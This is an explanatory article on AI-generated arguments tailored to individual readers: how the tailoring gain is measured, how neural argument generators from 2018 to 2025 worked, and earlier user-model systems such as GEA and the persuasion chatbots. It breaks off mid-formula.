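# AI-generated arguments tailored to their readers: how they are made and what they do to belief and reasoning

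## What is a tailored argument, and how is its effect measured?

A tailored argument is a case for a position, adapted to a particular reader. Canvassers tailor their arguments to the person at the door, and political campaigns do this more coarsely through microtargeting, which means sending different messages to narrowly defined groups. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a new argument for each reader in seconds, using whatever information they have about that person. Researchers use experiments to test whether readers then change their minds more than they would have anyway, and they take most of their concepts from older work in psychology and the study of argument.

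A chatbot might argue for closing a town's high street to cars on Saturdays in different ways to different readers. One reader owns a bakery there and has told the chatbot that she fears losing customers. The chatbot might tell her that people on foot stop at shop windows that drivers pass, and that vans can still deliver before nine. Another reader is a grandfather who rarely shops on the street but cares a lot about the town's traditions. The chatbot might tell him about the Saturday market that stood there before traffic pushed it out, and present the closure as a way to give the town its meeting place back.

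Both texts support the closure, so they have the same stance, which is the side that a person or an argument takes on a question. They differ in their claims. A claim is a single contestable statement, such as "vans can still deliver before nine". *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims* (Alshomary, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes claims as the main units from which people build arguments. A generic argument supports the same position, but its author knows nothing about the reader. Here it might cover trade, road safety and clean air in whatever order seems likely to suit most people. Tailoring means changing an argument's content, framing or style to suit what the writer knows or infers about the reader. The information the writer has about the reader is called the reader profile.

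### What changes, and on what grounds

The baker's version differs from the generic one mainly in the reasons it gives. The grandfather's also differs in its moral framing, presenting the closure as a duty to the town's past. A writer can also swap the examples, soften the tone, or address the reader's main worry at the start instead of the end. These changes to the text can be based on different kinds of information about the reader, such as demographics, a personality score, moral values, the reasons the reader has given for an opinion, or months of past conversations. A chatbot could bring up tradition because the grandfather said he valued it, or merely because he is seventy-four.

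Guessing a reader's motivations from his age is easier than measuring them, but more likely to be wrong. In *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experiments on messages matched to people's motivations, and compared studies that measured those motivations with studies that inferred them from group membership. They point out that the United States often ranks as the most individualistic country in the world, yet many Americans hold more collectivist than individualist values, so a message that appeals to individualism because its readers are American will be a poor match for many of them. They expected matching to have a larger effect when motivations were measured directly. The effect was larger, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the two sets of studies also differed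 in other ways.

### The ideas behind the experiments

In argumentation theory, arguing well includes paying attention to the audience. Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser held that debaters who want to resolve a disagreement weigh three things at each move: which points are available on the topic, what the audience demands, and how to present the point. Alshomary and colleagues give the example of a debate on Donald Trump. A critic who knows that the audience is middle-class workers would choose Trump's tax plans over immigration and health care, and word the claim around harm to the poor and the middle class. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser considered such manoeuvring legitimate unless it breaks a rule of reasonable discussion.

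Moral foundations theory offers one way to define the loose notion of "audience demand" more precisely. The theory sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care for others and protection from harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. In surveys, American liberals tend to put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. Critics dispute how well the survey evidence supports such distinct moral profiles. Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the reader's values, even when the position's usual supporters would argue for it differently.

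The sociologist Robb Willer told Stanford News (2015) that "moral reframing is not intuitive to people," and his studies with the psychologist Matthew Feinberg support this. They asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences that would persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, with a chance of a $50 bonus for those who succeeded. Some 74% appealed to liberal values and only 9% to conservative ones, while 34% wrote something that contradicted conservative values. Similarly, conservatives who had to persuade liberals that English should be the official language mostly appealed to conservative values.

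Feinberg and Willer then tested whether reframing works. In one experiment, 261 university alumni each read a defense of same-sex marriage based on fairness, a defense based on loyalty (same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans), or a history of skiing. Among conservatives, support for same-sex marriage was 0.52 points higher on a five-point scale after the loyalty article than after the skiing article. Support after the fairness article was about the same as after the skiing article. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.52-point difference ran from 0.02 to 1.02, so the experiment is better evidence that reframing can help than of how much it helps.

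The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, helps explain why a better fit should change anyone's mind. In this model, people's attitudes can change by a central route, where they think through the content of a message, or by a peripheral route, where they respond to surface cues such as how likeable or familiar its source seems. Which route they take depends largely on their motivation and ability to process the message, according to Lumen Learning's textbook *Attitudes and Persuasion*. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and stand up better to later counter-arguments.

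Tailoring could act through either route. The baker may read more carefully because her income is at stake, while the grandfather may warm to a text that sounds like his neighbours. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, expect a message set in the reader's context to do both, because it is more relevant and feels familiar. But careful reading can also work against the persuader. If the promise about delivery vans is flimsy, the baker is likely to notice. Most research on matching messages to people has concluded that it helps, but Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, also describe cases in which it backfired.

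Health researchers came to tailoring through leaflets and programmes meant to get people to exercise or stop smoking. In *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues (2008) described the results as "generally positive but not consistently so". They suspected that "tailoring" covered several different things, and split it into personalisation, feedback and content matching.

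Personalisation here has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech: signalling that a message is meant for a particular reader. A message can address the reader by name (identification), state that it was prepared just for her (raising expectation), or use a setting she recognises from her own life (contextualisation). Feedback gives the reader information about herself, as a plain description, a comparison with other people or a judgement. Content matching chooses the substance of the message based on the factors that drive her behaviour, such as what she knows, what she expects to happen and what she feels able to do.

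CDC's *This Just In* (2010), a bulletin from the US public health agency, gives an example of a message about exercise that combines personalisation, feedback and content matching. The phrase "Based on the information you provided" and the mention of the reader's two young children are personalisation. Telling her that she gets less exercise than the Surgeon General recommends is descriptive feedback. The list of ways around her lack of time and her fear of injury is content matching.

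Only the list gives the baker a new reason or a new means to act. A chatbot that greeted her by name and then gave the generic argument would have tailored it only superficially, and some evidence suggests that superficial tailoring has little effect. *Examining the (In)effectiveness of Personalized Communication* reports an experiment in which 289 people received either a generic newsletter or one personalised with identification, raised expectation, contextualisation or all three. The personalised newsletters were no more persuasive than the generic one.

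### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

After reading the argument tailored to her, the baker may agree more with the proposal, understand it better, or only think the text was persuasive.

Most persuasion experiments aim to measure changed belief, usually by asking people how much they agree with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. But "changed belief" can cover several outcomes. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, define a belief as a probability judgment, an attitude as an evaluation and a behaviour as an overt action. The baker might come to believe that the closure would probably not hurt her takings, but still dislike the idea and sign the petition against it. For AI advice, Yazan and colleagues similarly distinguish a change in attitude from reliance, which means following the advice in an actual decision.

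Researchers have to test understanding separately from agreement. They can ask her to explain how the closure would work, or to state the best reason on each side. She could do this well without changing her rating on the agreement scale, and a false claim could move that rating by twenty points.

Readers' ratings of a message are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to mistake for persuasion. Feinberg and Willer measured both ratings and support for the policy. Liberals who read a case for military spending based on fairness (the armed forces as a way out of poverty) rated it 0.93 points more persuasive, on a five-point scale, than other liberals rated a version based on loyalty and authority. Their support for the spending was also 0.52 points higher. The two measures may not always agree, since people can admire an argument without being moved by it, or rate it highly because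 they already agreed with it.

### Isolating the tailoring gain

Now suppose that researchers assign people at random to three groups and ask all of them how far they agree with the Saturday closure. The control group reads something unrelated and averages 50 out of 100. A second group reads a generic argument by an AI and averages 58. A third group reads arguments that the same AI has tailored to each person, and averages 59. (The numbers are invented.)

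The persuasive effect of an argument is the difference in average agreement between the people who met it and the control group. The tailoring gain is the persuasive effect of the tailored argument minus that of a generic one from the same source:

- generic argument: 58 − 50 = 8 points
- tailored argument: 59 − 50 = 9 points
- tailoring gain: 9 − 8 = 1 point

So the untailored argument moves people 8 points, and tailoring adds 1. An experiment with only the control group and the tailored argument would have found a 9-point effect, and a careless reader might have attributed all 9 points to tailoring. The 1-point gain from tailoring can be calculated without the control group's score of 50, but that score is needed to tell whether the gain is most of the total effect or a small addition to it.

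A gain of this size is also hard to detect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point effect, and nearly 10,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the 1-point gain. A study of a few hundred people that finds "no significant benefit" from tailoring may therefore have had little chance of detecting a small one.

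Comparisons between AI and people can confuse the effect of tailoring with the effect of who wrote the argument. Suppose the researchers drop the generic AI argument and compare the tailored one with arguments by human writers who have seen no profile. If readers of the human texts average 54, the tailored AI argument leads by 5 points, but the generic AI argument, at 58, would already have led by 4. The comparison changes both the writer and the writer's information, and researchers can separate the two effects only by including an AI that writes without the profile. Yazan and colleagues likewise argue that experiments on AI persuasion should include an untailored assistant. To find out whether people would gain as much from the profile as the AI does, the experiment also needs human writers who have it.

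Another useful control deliberately gives the baker the text about the old market and the grandfather the one about shop windows. Each text is as specific as before but goes to the wrong person. If these readers also average 59, the extra point cannot have come from the fit between text and reader. The tailored texts may just have been more concrete than the generic one. If the mismatched readers average 55, fit does matter, but only one point of the 4-point gap between matched and mismatched readers is the gain from tailoring, and the other three are the harm done by the wrong text.

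That harm can be large. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) showed 1,101 American adults one of three adverts for an invented charity that worked on crime and policing. The charity's goals were liberal, conservative or politically neutral, depending on the advert. People across the political spectrum responded alike to the neutral advert. The regression estimated that strong liberals rated the charity about 0.2 standard deviations higher after the liberal advert than after the neutral one, and about 1.3 lower after the conservative one. A comparison of only the liberal and conservative adverts would have shown a gap of nearly 1.6, mostly due to the harm from mismatching. For strong conservatives, matching raised ratings by roughly 0.35 and mismatching lowered them by 0.76, while moderates liked the neutral advert best. The adverts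 stated their politics openly, so a chatbot's wrong guess about a reader would probably do less harm. Still, the 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that, across the field, matching also looked most effective when compared with a message that conflicted with the reader's motivations.

The tailoring gain also depends on the generic argument used for comparison. Its author usually writes it to appeal to the average person, so it already suits many readers, and it suits more of them when people are alike. In a town where nearly everyone worries about trade, a sensible generic argument would open with trade, and the tailoring gain would be close to zero even if the AI knew a lot about each resident.

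## How did neural networks learn to write arguments?

A computer can now write a generic argument from a one-sentence instruction, but in 2018 this was still an open research problem. Older programs either planned an argument with hand-written rules or searched for existing arguments and put them in order, and the results were often repetitive and disjointed. Researchers then gave neural networks a statement on a controversial issue and had them write an argument against it (or, in some later work, for it).

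Most of the systems researchers built over the next few years worked in stages. They first retrieved relevant material, then planned what to say and in what order, and finally wrote the sentences. Large language models have since replaced these systems, although many newer systems still retrieve material and plan.

### Talking points first, then text

Hua and Wang (2018), in *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence*, took their training data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Hua and Wang used each post as the input and the replies that had won a delta or drawn more upvotes than downvotes as the arguments to imitate. They concentrated on politics, which left 12,549 posts with about nine replies each.

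Their system first searches Wikipedia for evidence, building its queries from words that are unusually common in the post compared with other posts. For a post arguing that the government should have access to private emails, the query for the first sentence was "the government, my e-mails, national security". The system then ranks the paragraphs and sentences of the articles it finds by how many words, especially rare ones, they share with the post, and keeps the closest matches.

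The post and the evidence go into an encoder, a neural network that converts text into numbers. It produces one list of numbers for each word, and each list also reflects the words on either side. A decoder does the reverse. It produces text one word at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary. Those probabilities depend on the words so far and on a weighted average of the encoder's lists. The network recalculates the weights at every step, so different parts of the input matter at different moments (a technique called attention). Training adjusts the network to make the human reply more probable. For an input x and a reply y with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity to maximise is

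log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Networks of this kind usually had one decoder, but Hua and Wang's best version had two. The keyphrase decoder produced a list of talking points, such as "right to privacy" and "political corruption". The argument decoder then produced the reply, with attention to both the input and the talking points. Nobody had written talking points for the keyphrase decoder to learn from, so Hua and Wang trained it on evidence phrases that shared words with the human reply.

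The system also had to avoid bland output. A decoder that always picks the most probable words tends to produce "I don't agree with you", which suits almost any post. So every ten words, the system compares several candidate texts and favours those that cover more of the post's content words.

They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many of the words and two-word sequences in a machine's text also appear in a human reply. The two-decoder system scored 24.5. A plain encoder-decoder network scored 10.2 when it received only the post, and 18.0 when it also received the evidence. More than 75% of the plain network's outputs contained a stock phrase like "I don't think so", compared with 16% of the two-decoder system's.

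Bland text can raise a BLEU score, though. When Hua and Wang supplied better evidence, found by searching with the words of the human reply, the score fell to 17.8. Their explanation was that the weaker evidence had led to more stock phrases, which count as matches because people use them too.

Three human judges then rated texts for 30 posts on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Grammar | Informativeness | Relevance |
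|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied from Wikipedia | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Plain encoder-decoder network | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Hua and Wang's system | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The judges preferred the copied sentences on every measure. The new system scored higher than the plain network on content but lower on grammar, and both wrote poorly. For example, the new system's answer to a post claiming that Putin was trying to re-form the Soviet Union included the line "So we're talking going to ignore the wars of the world."

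### CANDELA: a plan for each sentence

A year later, Hua, Hu and Wang (2019) presented a successor called CANDELA in *Argument Generation with Retrieval, Planning, and Realization*. Wikipedia contains mostly facts, and they wanted opinions and reasoning as well, so they added articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. The index covered about 12 million articles, which they cut into 120 million short passages. CANDELA also discards passages that take the same side as the post, since it is designed to argue against it.

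The 2018 system produced all its talking points in one go. CANDELA chooses them sentence by sentence. It first extracts a stock of keyphrases from the post and the passages, about 129 per post in the tests. Before each sentence, a planning decoder gives every keyphrase a score between 0 and 1:

score of phrase m for sentence j = sigmoid(eₘ W sⱼ₋₁)

Here eₘ is the list of numbers that represents the phrase, sⱼ₋₁ represents the plan for the previous sentence, W is a table of weights learned in training, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The planner selects every phrase that scores above 0.5, always includes the highest-scoring one, and never uses a phrase in more than one sentence. A second decoder then writes the sentence.

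The planner also picks one of two styles for each sentence. A "content" sentence makes a substantive point, while a "filler" sentence contains a general remark or a rhetorical move such as "In theory I agree with you". The training sentences didn't come with these labels, so Hua and colleagues assigned them using rough rules based on length and topic words.

On the new test set, CANDELA had a BLEU score of 12.0, compared with 8.3 for a plain network given the same keyphrases and passages, and 3.6 for a rebuilt version of the 2018 system. The 2018 system's earlier score of 24.5 came from different test data with longer target texts, so BLEU is only useful for comparing systems on the same test. Removing the passages and leaving only the keyphrases barely changed CANDELA's score, which suggests that the passages were useful mainly as a source of things to mention.

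Three judges rated arguments for 40 posts. CANDELA averaged 4.6 out of 5 for grammar, up from 3.9 for the 2018 system. For appropriateness it averaged 3.0, up from 2.3, while human replies averaged 4.2. Under the rating guidelines, a 3 meant only that an argument contained relevant words and probably took a different side. The judges ranked the human reply first about 76% of the time and CANDELA's 3% of the time. CANDELA's sentences were mostly grammatical, but together they didn't form a coherent argument. One argument about women's pay stated that "the wage gap does not have to do with the gender pay gap".

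### Control by topic, stance and aspect

With CANDELA, the planner decides which reasons to give. A person who wants an argument about cost, say, has no direct way to ask for one. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2021), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, made the choice explicit with a control code, a short label in front of the text. The code "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" gives the topic, the stance and the aspect, meaning the core reason on which the argument rests. In response their model, Arg-CTRL, writes a single sentence, for instance that people who live near nuclear plants have a higher risk of cancer. (Nothing in the method checks whether the sentence is true.)

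Schiller and colleagues started from CTRL, an existing language model with 1.63 billion parameters. To get labelled training sentences, they collected up to 1.5 million documents on each of eight topics from web pages and Reddit. Classifiers then kept the sentences that contained an argument and sorted them into pro and con. Another model, trained on 5,032 hand-labelled examples, marked the aspects. Finally, they grouped the sentences by topic, stance and aspect, and continued training CTRL with the matching code c in front of each stretch of text. CTRL thus learned P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c), the probability of the next word given the earlier words and the code.

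To test the effect of the aspect labels, the researchers trained another version on topic and stance alone, then prompted it for specific aspects. The requested aspect, or a synonym, appeared in 8% of its sentences, compared with 74% for the web version trained with aspect labels and 79% for the Reddit version.

Quality was more mixed. Two language researchers compared 100 generated sentences with arguments from debate websites and judged the generated sentence at least as persuasive in 33% of cases. They often disagreed about persuasiveness, so this figure is rough.

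The codes also make it simple to counter an argument by finding its aspects, keeping them, and switching the stance. Given the complaint that school uniforms are expensive, the model generated the reply that they cost little more than "a regular shirt and shorts".

Aspect control is close to what tailoring requires. Someone arguing for the Saturday closure could request "trade" for the baker and "tradition" for the grandfather. But the writer would have to choose the aspect for each reader, and Arg-CTRL couldn't have written these arguments, because it produced nonsensical repetition on topics outside its eight. *ArgU* (2023) extended control to the argument's form, using codes for stance and type of reasoning. It first generates a template of the argument and then turns the template into text.

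### IBM's Project Debater

IBM had been working on a much larger system, Project Debater, since 2012. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it could give speeches in a live debate and respond to a human opponent. The researchers thought it implausible that a single neural network could do all this, so they divided the work among many components. Much of each speech consists of sentences that journalists had already written, which the system retrieves, filters, clusters and rephrases.

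1. Retrieve. Before any debate, the system splits about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexes them. Once it has a motion, it searches for sentences likely to contain a claim or a piece of evidence.
2. Filter. Neural networks rank the sentences by how likely they are to be relevant arguments, and further models work out which side each one supports. The system drops sentences that fall below strict confidence thresholds or repeat a point.
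3. Cluster. It groups the remaining arguments by meaning and finds a theme for each group, such as "poverty". The best groups become paragraphs.
4. Rephrase. It rewords the material for fluency and fits it into a fixed template, which runs from a greeting through general arguments to specific ones.

A separate store holds arguments that people wrote or edited for whole classes of debate. In a debate about banning something, for example, the system can raise the risk of a black market. For rebuttals, the system lists claims the opponent might make, checks a transcript of the opponent's speech for them, and answers those it finds.

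In February 2019 Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Whoever gained more votes would win, and 79% of the audience already favoured subsidies, so the machine had far fewer people left to convince. Two years later Nature Asia reported that the machine had yet to win a debate.

Because audience votes are a noisy measure, Slonim and colleagues also ran a blind test on 78 motions. Fifteen people rated each opening speech from 1 to 5. Project Debater scored higher than every automatic alternative, including speeches by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It even beat speeches assembled from arguments that people had written or checked. Human experts scored slightly higher than Project Debater.

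In another test, raters read two Project Debater speeches with a human opponent's speech in between. On 50 of the 78 motions, their average agreement that Project Debater gave a "decent performance" was at least 4 out of 5. This result is weaker evidence than the first because the test compared Project Debater only with deliberately poor controls.

The failures came from the way the system assembled its speeches. For a motion on artificial insemination, it included arguments about livestock. Some speeches were short of material because the newspapers had published little about the topic or the filters had removed too much. In a separate set of 36 motions, the lowest-rated debates averaged 793 words of Project Debater's speech, and the highest-rated averaged 1,496.

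### What replaced these systems, and what survived

By 2025, a single language model could write a strong debate speech, although Slonim and colleagues had presumed that debating was not "readily amenable to a single end-to-end solution". In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) simply asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a 600-word speech on each of a set of topics from the Project Debater tests. Five language models acting as judges all rated its speeches above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments with human participants in which AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters in written conversation.

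Large language models made the old writing stage obsolete because they can write fluent, coherent prose without specialized components. Systems still use retrieval because a model can get facts wrong or argue without evidence. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a simple version that fetches ten documents from an argument search engine and adds them to the model's prompt along with the debate so far. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves from past debates instead, so that the model can adapt earlier arguments and rebuttals as well as facts.

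Planning has become more ambitious. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, criticise Project Debater's fixed template because it could not adapt as a debate unfolded. Their own system, TreeDebater, prepares by building a tree of possible replies, replies to those replies, and so on. It then scores each argument x, looking k moves ahead:

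fₖ(x) = f₀(x) − γ · max fₖ₋₁(reply to x)

The first term is the argument's immediate effect. The formula subtracts the strength of the opponent's best reply, scaled down by a factor γ because the opponent may not pursue it. "Vans can still deliver before nine" loses value if the baker can answer that her flour comes at ten. It regains some if the supplier could easily come earlier. In full debates, human evaluators preferred TreeDebater 3.5 times as often as a rival system built on the same language model. Both systems could retrieve evidence, so the result suggests that planning helps even when the prose is fluent.

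Ordinary instructions have replaced control codes. A user can ask for a case against nuclear power that focuses on cancer, or name a topic that nobody prepared in advance. Researchers have been slower to use this freedom. Jin, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArgGenBench* that existing studies mostly controlled topic, stance or key aspects, and they built a benchmark of more complex instructions.

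### No model of the reader

None of the systems from 2018 to 2021 described above had a reader profile. Project Debater chose its arguments by relevance and quality, regardless of the audience. Early exceptions elsewhere included the belief-based generator by Alshomary and colleagues and the later Moral Debater. But in 2026, Hu's *ARGUS* still described existing methods as "largely audience-agnostic" and proposed an explicit audience model.

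A ChangeMyView post gives a particular person's opinion, with about 350 words of their own reasons, so it is odd that Hua and Wang's system had no separate record of what the poster believed or valued. Its encoder could pick up some of those reasons. But the system searched for evidence by topic, then re-ranked the results to favor those that repeated the post's words, whether or not those words touched on the poster's main worry.

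The evaluations didn't test whether the output changed anyone's mind either. They compared it with human text or asked raters how good it was. Deltas did record changed minds, but Hua and Wang used them only to select training replies, and a reply that hadn't changed the poster's mind could still qualify if other users upvoted it.

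## How did earlier systems take account of the reader?

Programs adapted their arguments to readers well before neural networks could write. They used a stored description of the reader, called a user model, and hand-written rules for turning it into text. They covered narrow subjects, such as houses or restaurants, where a person's preferences are fairly easy to put into numbers. Opinions proved harder to quantify, and researchers tried several substitutes for them, including the reader's concerns, stances on political issues and moral values.

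### Reasons weighted by preference

Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, describe a program called the Generator of Evaluative Arguments, or GEA, which recommends houses. Its user model is a tree. The value of a house branches into location, quality and amenities, and these branch into details such as the distance to work or the view. Each branch has a weight for how much it matters to the buyer. GEA also converts every fact about a house into a score from 0 to 1. For one buyer in their example, a park a mile away scores 1 − 1/3.2 = 0.69. The predicted value of the house is the weighted sum of the scores:

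v = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a fact about the house, vᵢ(xᵢ) is its score for this buyer and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

In an invented example, a house scores 0.5 for location, 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for amenities. A buyer who gives these weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 should value the house at 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.59. For a second buyer, with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the value should be 0.15 + 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.71. Quality contributes twice as much to the second total as to the first, so an argument for the second buyer should probably open with quality.

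GEA uses calculations of this kind to decide what to include, how to order it, and how to word it. *An Advanced System* (Horacek, 2013) lists the rules. GEA describes strong reasons in detail and mentions weak ones briefly or leaves them out. It puts the strongest reason first and another strong one last. It also mentions drawbacks, and puts them before the supporting reasons if the buyer already knows about them.

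GEA generated two different recommendations for a Victorian house with a river view on a busy street. One buyer's text began with the "reasonable" location, including the easy access to shops, and then described the quality of the house as "good". The other buyer's favourite style was Victorian, so that buyer's text began with the "excellent" quality and the Victorian architecture, and did not mention the shops. Both texts mentioned the intense traffic.

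Carenini and Moore tested GEA on 40 people, ten in each of four groups. *Evaluating User-Tailored Evaluative Arguments*, by Carenini, reports all four. Participants filled in a questionnaire that measured how much weight they gave each aspect of a house, then picked their four favourite houses from a database. The software then generated a new house that should appeal to that person. One group learned only that this house had come on the market. The other three also read an argument for it, which was either tailored and concise, tailored and long-winded, or generic and concise. For the generic argument, GEA gave every aspect equal weight. Everyone could see all the facts about the house on the screen, so the arguments could change what people paid attention to but couldn't add new facts.

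Participants then rated the new house and the others on their shortlist. The score below is in standard deviations, and 0 means the participant liked the new house as much as the average house on the shortlist.

| Group | Liking for the new house |
|---|---|
| Tailored, concise argument | 0.88 |
| Generic, concise argument | 0.33 |
| No argument | 0.25 |
| Tailored, long argument | 0.05 |

The tailoring gain was therefore 0.55, which Carenini and Moore first reported as statistically significant (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because each group had only ten people. The groups also didn't differ significantly in whether people added the new house to their shortlist. Carenini and Moore returned to the experiment in *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006), where they described the benefit of tailoring as "only marginally confirmed" but still found a benefit from conciseness.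 The long argument used the same knowledge of the buyer as the short one, yet its readers liked the house no more than people who had read no argument.

Carenini also questioned whether a larger effect is always better. An adviser, unlike an advertiser, should want the buyer to like the house only as much as the buyer's own preferences justify. GEA's user model predicts that level, so Carenini could compare it with the ratings. Readers of the concise tailored argument liked the house 0.24 standard deviations more than predicted, while the other groups all liked it less than predicted. The 0.24 could easily be chance in so small a group, but the comparison offers a way to detect overselling. It is possible only because the system has an explicit record of what the buyer wants.

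Walker et al. (2004) used the same kind of weighted model in a system that recommends restaurants in New York. Sixteen people rated how clear and informative its responses were, some tailored to their own preferences and others to another participant's. They preferred the responses tailored to them, but the experiment had no generic version, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because responses tailored to someone else were worse than generic ones. Participants also didn't choose a restaurant. The main statistical test treated 384 pairs of ratings from the sixteen people as independent, so the result is less certain than it appears.

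### Chatbots that argued from people's concerns

People debating a policy can disagree about the facts as well as about what matters. Anthony Hunter's group at University College London therefore modelled a person's beliefs separately from their concerns, meaning the things that are important to them. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) gives the example of a hospital fundraiser who stops a professor in the street. The professor may well believe that donations would pay for both cancer research and hearing equipment, but is likely to care more about the research. The fundraiser has only one chance to persuade the professor, and so should talk about research.

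*Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with a chatbot that tried to get people to eat less meat. The chatbot could not understand what people typed. The researchers had collected counterarguments from vegetarians and kept the ones that meat eaters most often picked as good examples. At the start of each conversation, the chatbot asked whether the user was more concerned about health or about the environment and animals. A tailored version then presented twelve counterarguments about that concern, while a mixed version presented six about each regardless of the answer.

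Before and after the conversation, users said how likely they were to consider cutting down on meat, on a five-step scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". Fifty people used each version. Their answers rose by an average of 0.64 steps after the tailored version and 0.20 after the mixed one. The researchers also ran a more irritating pair of chatbots, which asked "Why do you eat meat then?" whenever a user agreed with a point. With that pair, answers rose by 0.44 steps after the tailored version and 0.10 after the mixed one. Across both pairs, ten of the 100 people who used a mixed version became less willing to cut down, and nobody who used a tailored version did.

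Users rejected about as many counterarguments in the tailored conversations as in the mixed ones (roughly 3.5 out of twelve in the first pair and four in the second). So people didn't find the arguments about the other concern any less true. They seem to have accepted them without changing their intentions, just as the baker might agree that a Saturday closure would clean the air and still oppose it because of her takings. The experiment measured only intentions, and only straight after the conversation, but the gain from tailoring is large given that the user had to answer only one question.

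Chalaguine and Hunter later let people type their own arguments to a chatbot, this time about university tuition fees. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) explains how the chatbot turns the text into numbers, looks for the most similar argument in a store of crowdsourced ones, and gives a matching reply. If no stored argument is similar enough, the chatbot gives a default reply that addresses the user's concerns.

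Hadoux and colleagues built a more elaborate chatbot on the same topic, using both beliefs and concerns. Its 146 arguments form a graph that records which argument attacks which, and users choose their replies from a menu. The chatbot infers what users care about from a short personality test and questions about their age, sex and so on, rather than asking them directly. Decision trees trained on 110 other people's answers predict which of any two concerns the user would rank higher. The chatbot estimates how far the user will believe each argument from the ratings of a separate set of participants.

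Before each reply, the chatbot uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique common in programs that play board games. It simulates 1,000 ways the conversation could continue and picks the reply with the best predicted outcome for belief and concerns together. For comparison, a second chatbot picked its counterarguments at random from those that applied. After excluding some submissions for technical problems, the researchers had 126 users of the tailored chatbot and 119 of the random one. All rated their opinion from −3 to 3 before and after the chat.

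| | Tailored chatbot | Random chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in opinion | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Average change when the chatbot had answered every argument | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| Users who moved towards the chatbot's side | 52% | 49% |
| Users who moved away from it | 41% | 37% |

Hadoux and colleagues concluded that tailoring had helped modestly because the change was statistically significant only for the tailored chatbot, but that doesn't follow. Two nearly identical results can fall on either side of the significance threshold, and these averages differed by only 0.02 points on a scale six points wide. The random chatbot also left more of its users' arguments unanswered, a disadvantage unrelated to tailoring. In conversations where the chatbot answered every argument, the random one had the larger average effect.

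The meat chatbot may have done better because it asked people about their concerns, while the tuition fees chatbot guessed them from personality and demographics and had only two concerns to choose between. This is only a plausible explanation, because the experiments also differed in topic and in what they compared tailoring with.

### Beliefs inferred from political stances

Other researchers looked for links between readers' traits and the arguments that persuade them. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) summarises several of these studies. Lukin and colleagues (2017) showed that an argument's persuasiveness correlates with the personality of its audience. Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie (2018) studied the effect of people's religious and political background. Khalid Al Khatib and colleagues (2020) found that adding information about people's beliefs, characteristics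 and personality made it easier to predict which arguments would persuade.

This suggests that a reader profile contains useful information, but predicting whether readers will change their minds doesn't tell a writer how to persuade them. For example, a model might learn that religious readers rarely change their minds about abortion without learning anything about which arguments would move them.

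Durmus and Cardie also collected a large dataset from debate.org, a website where people debated controversial topics and could list on their profiles their stance on up to 48 "big issues", such as the death penalty or gay marriage. In 2021 Alshomary and colleagues used this dataset to train systems that write a claim to match a person's beliefs. They kept users who had stated a stance on at least one big issue and written at least three arguments. A classifier then picked the sentence in each argument that looked most like a claim, and its choice was correct about 81% of the time in a sample of 100. The resulting dataset had 51,470 claims on 27,419 topics by 5,189 users.

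The stances serve as a proxy for the user's general beliefs. For instance, someone's views on the environment and the death penalty might help predict what they would say about whaling. The researchers tried two ways of giving these stances to a neural network.

One was an encoder-decoder network like those of Hua and Wang, with an extra input for the user. The stances become a list of zeros and ones, U, and the network converts it into a shorter list of 16 numbers, V:

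V = σ(W·U)

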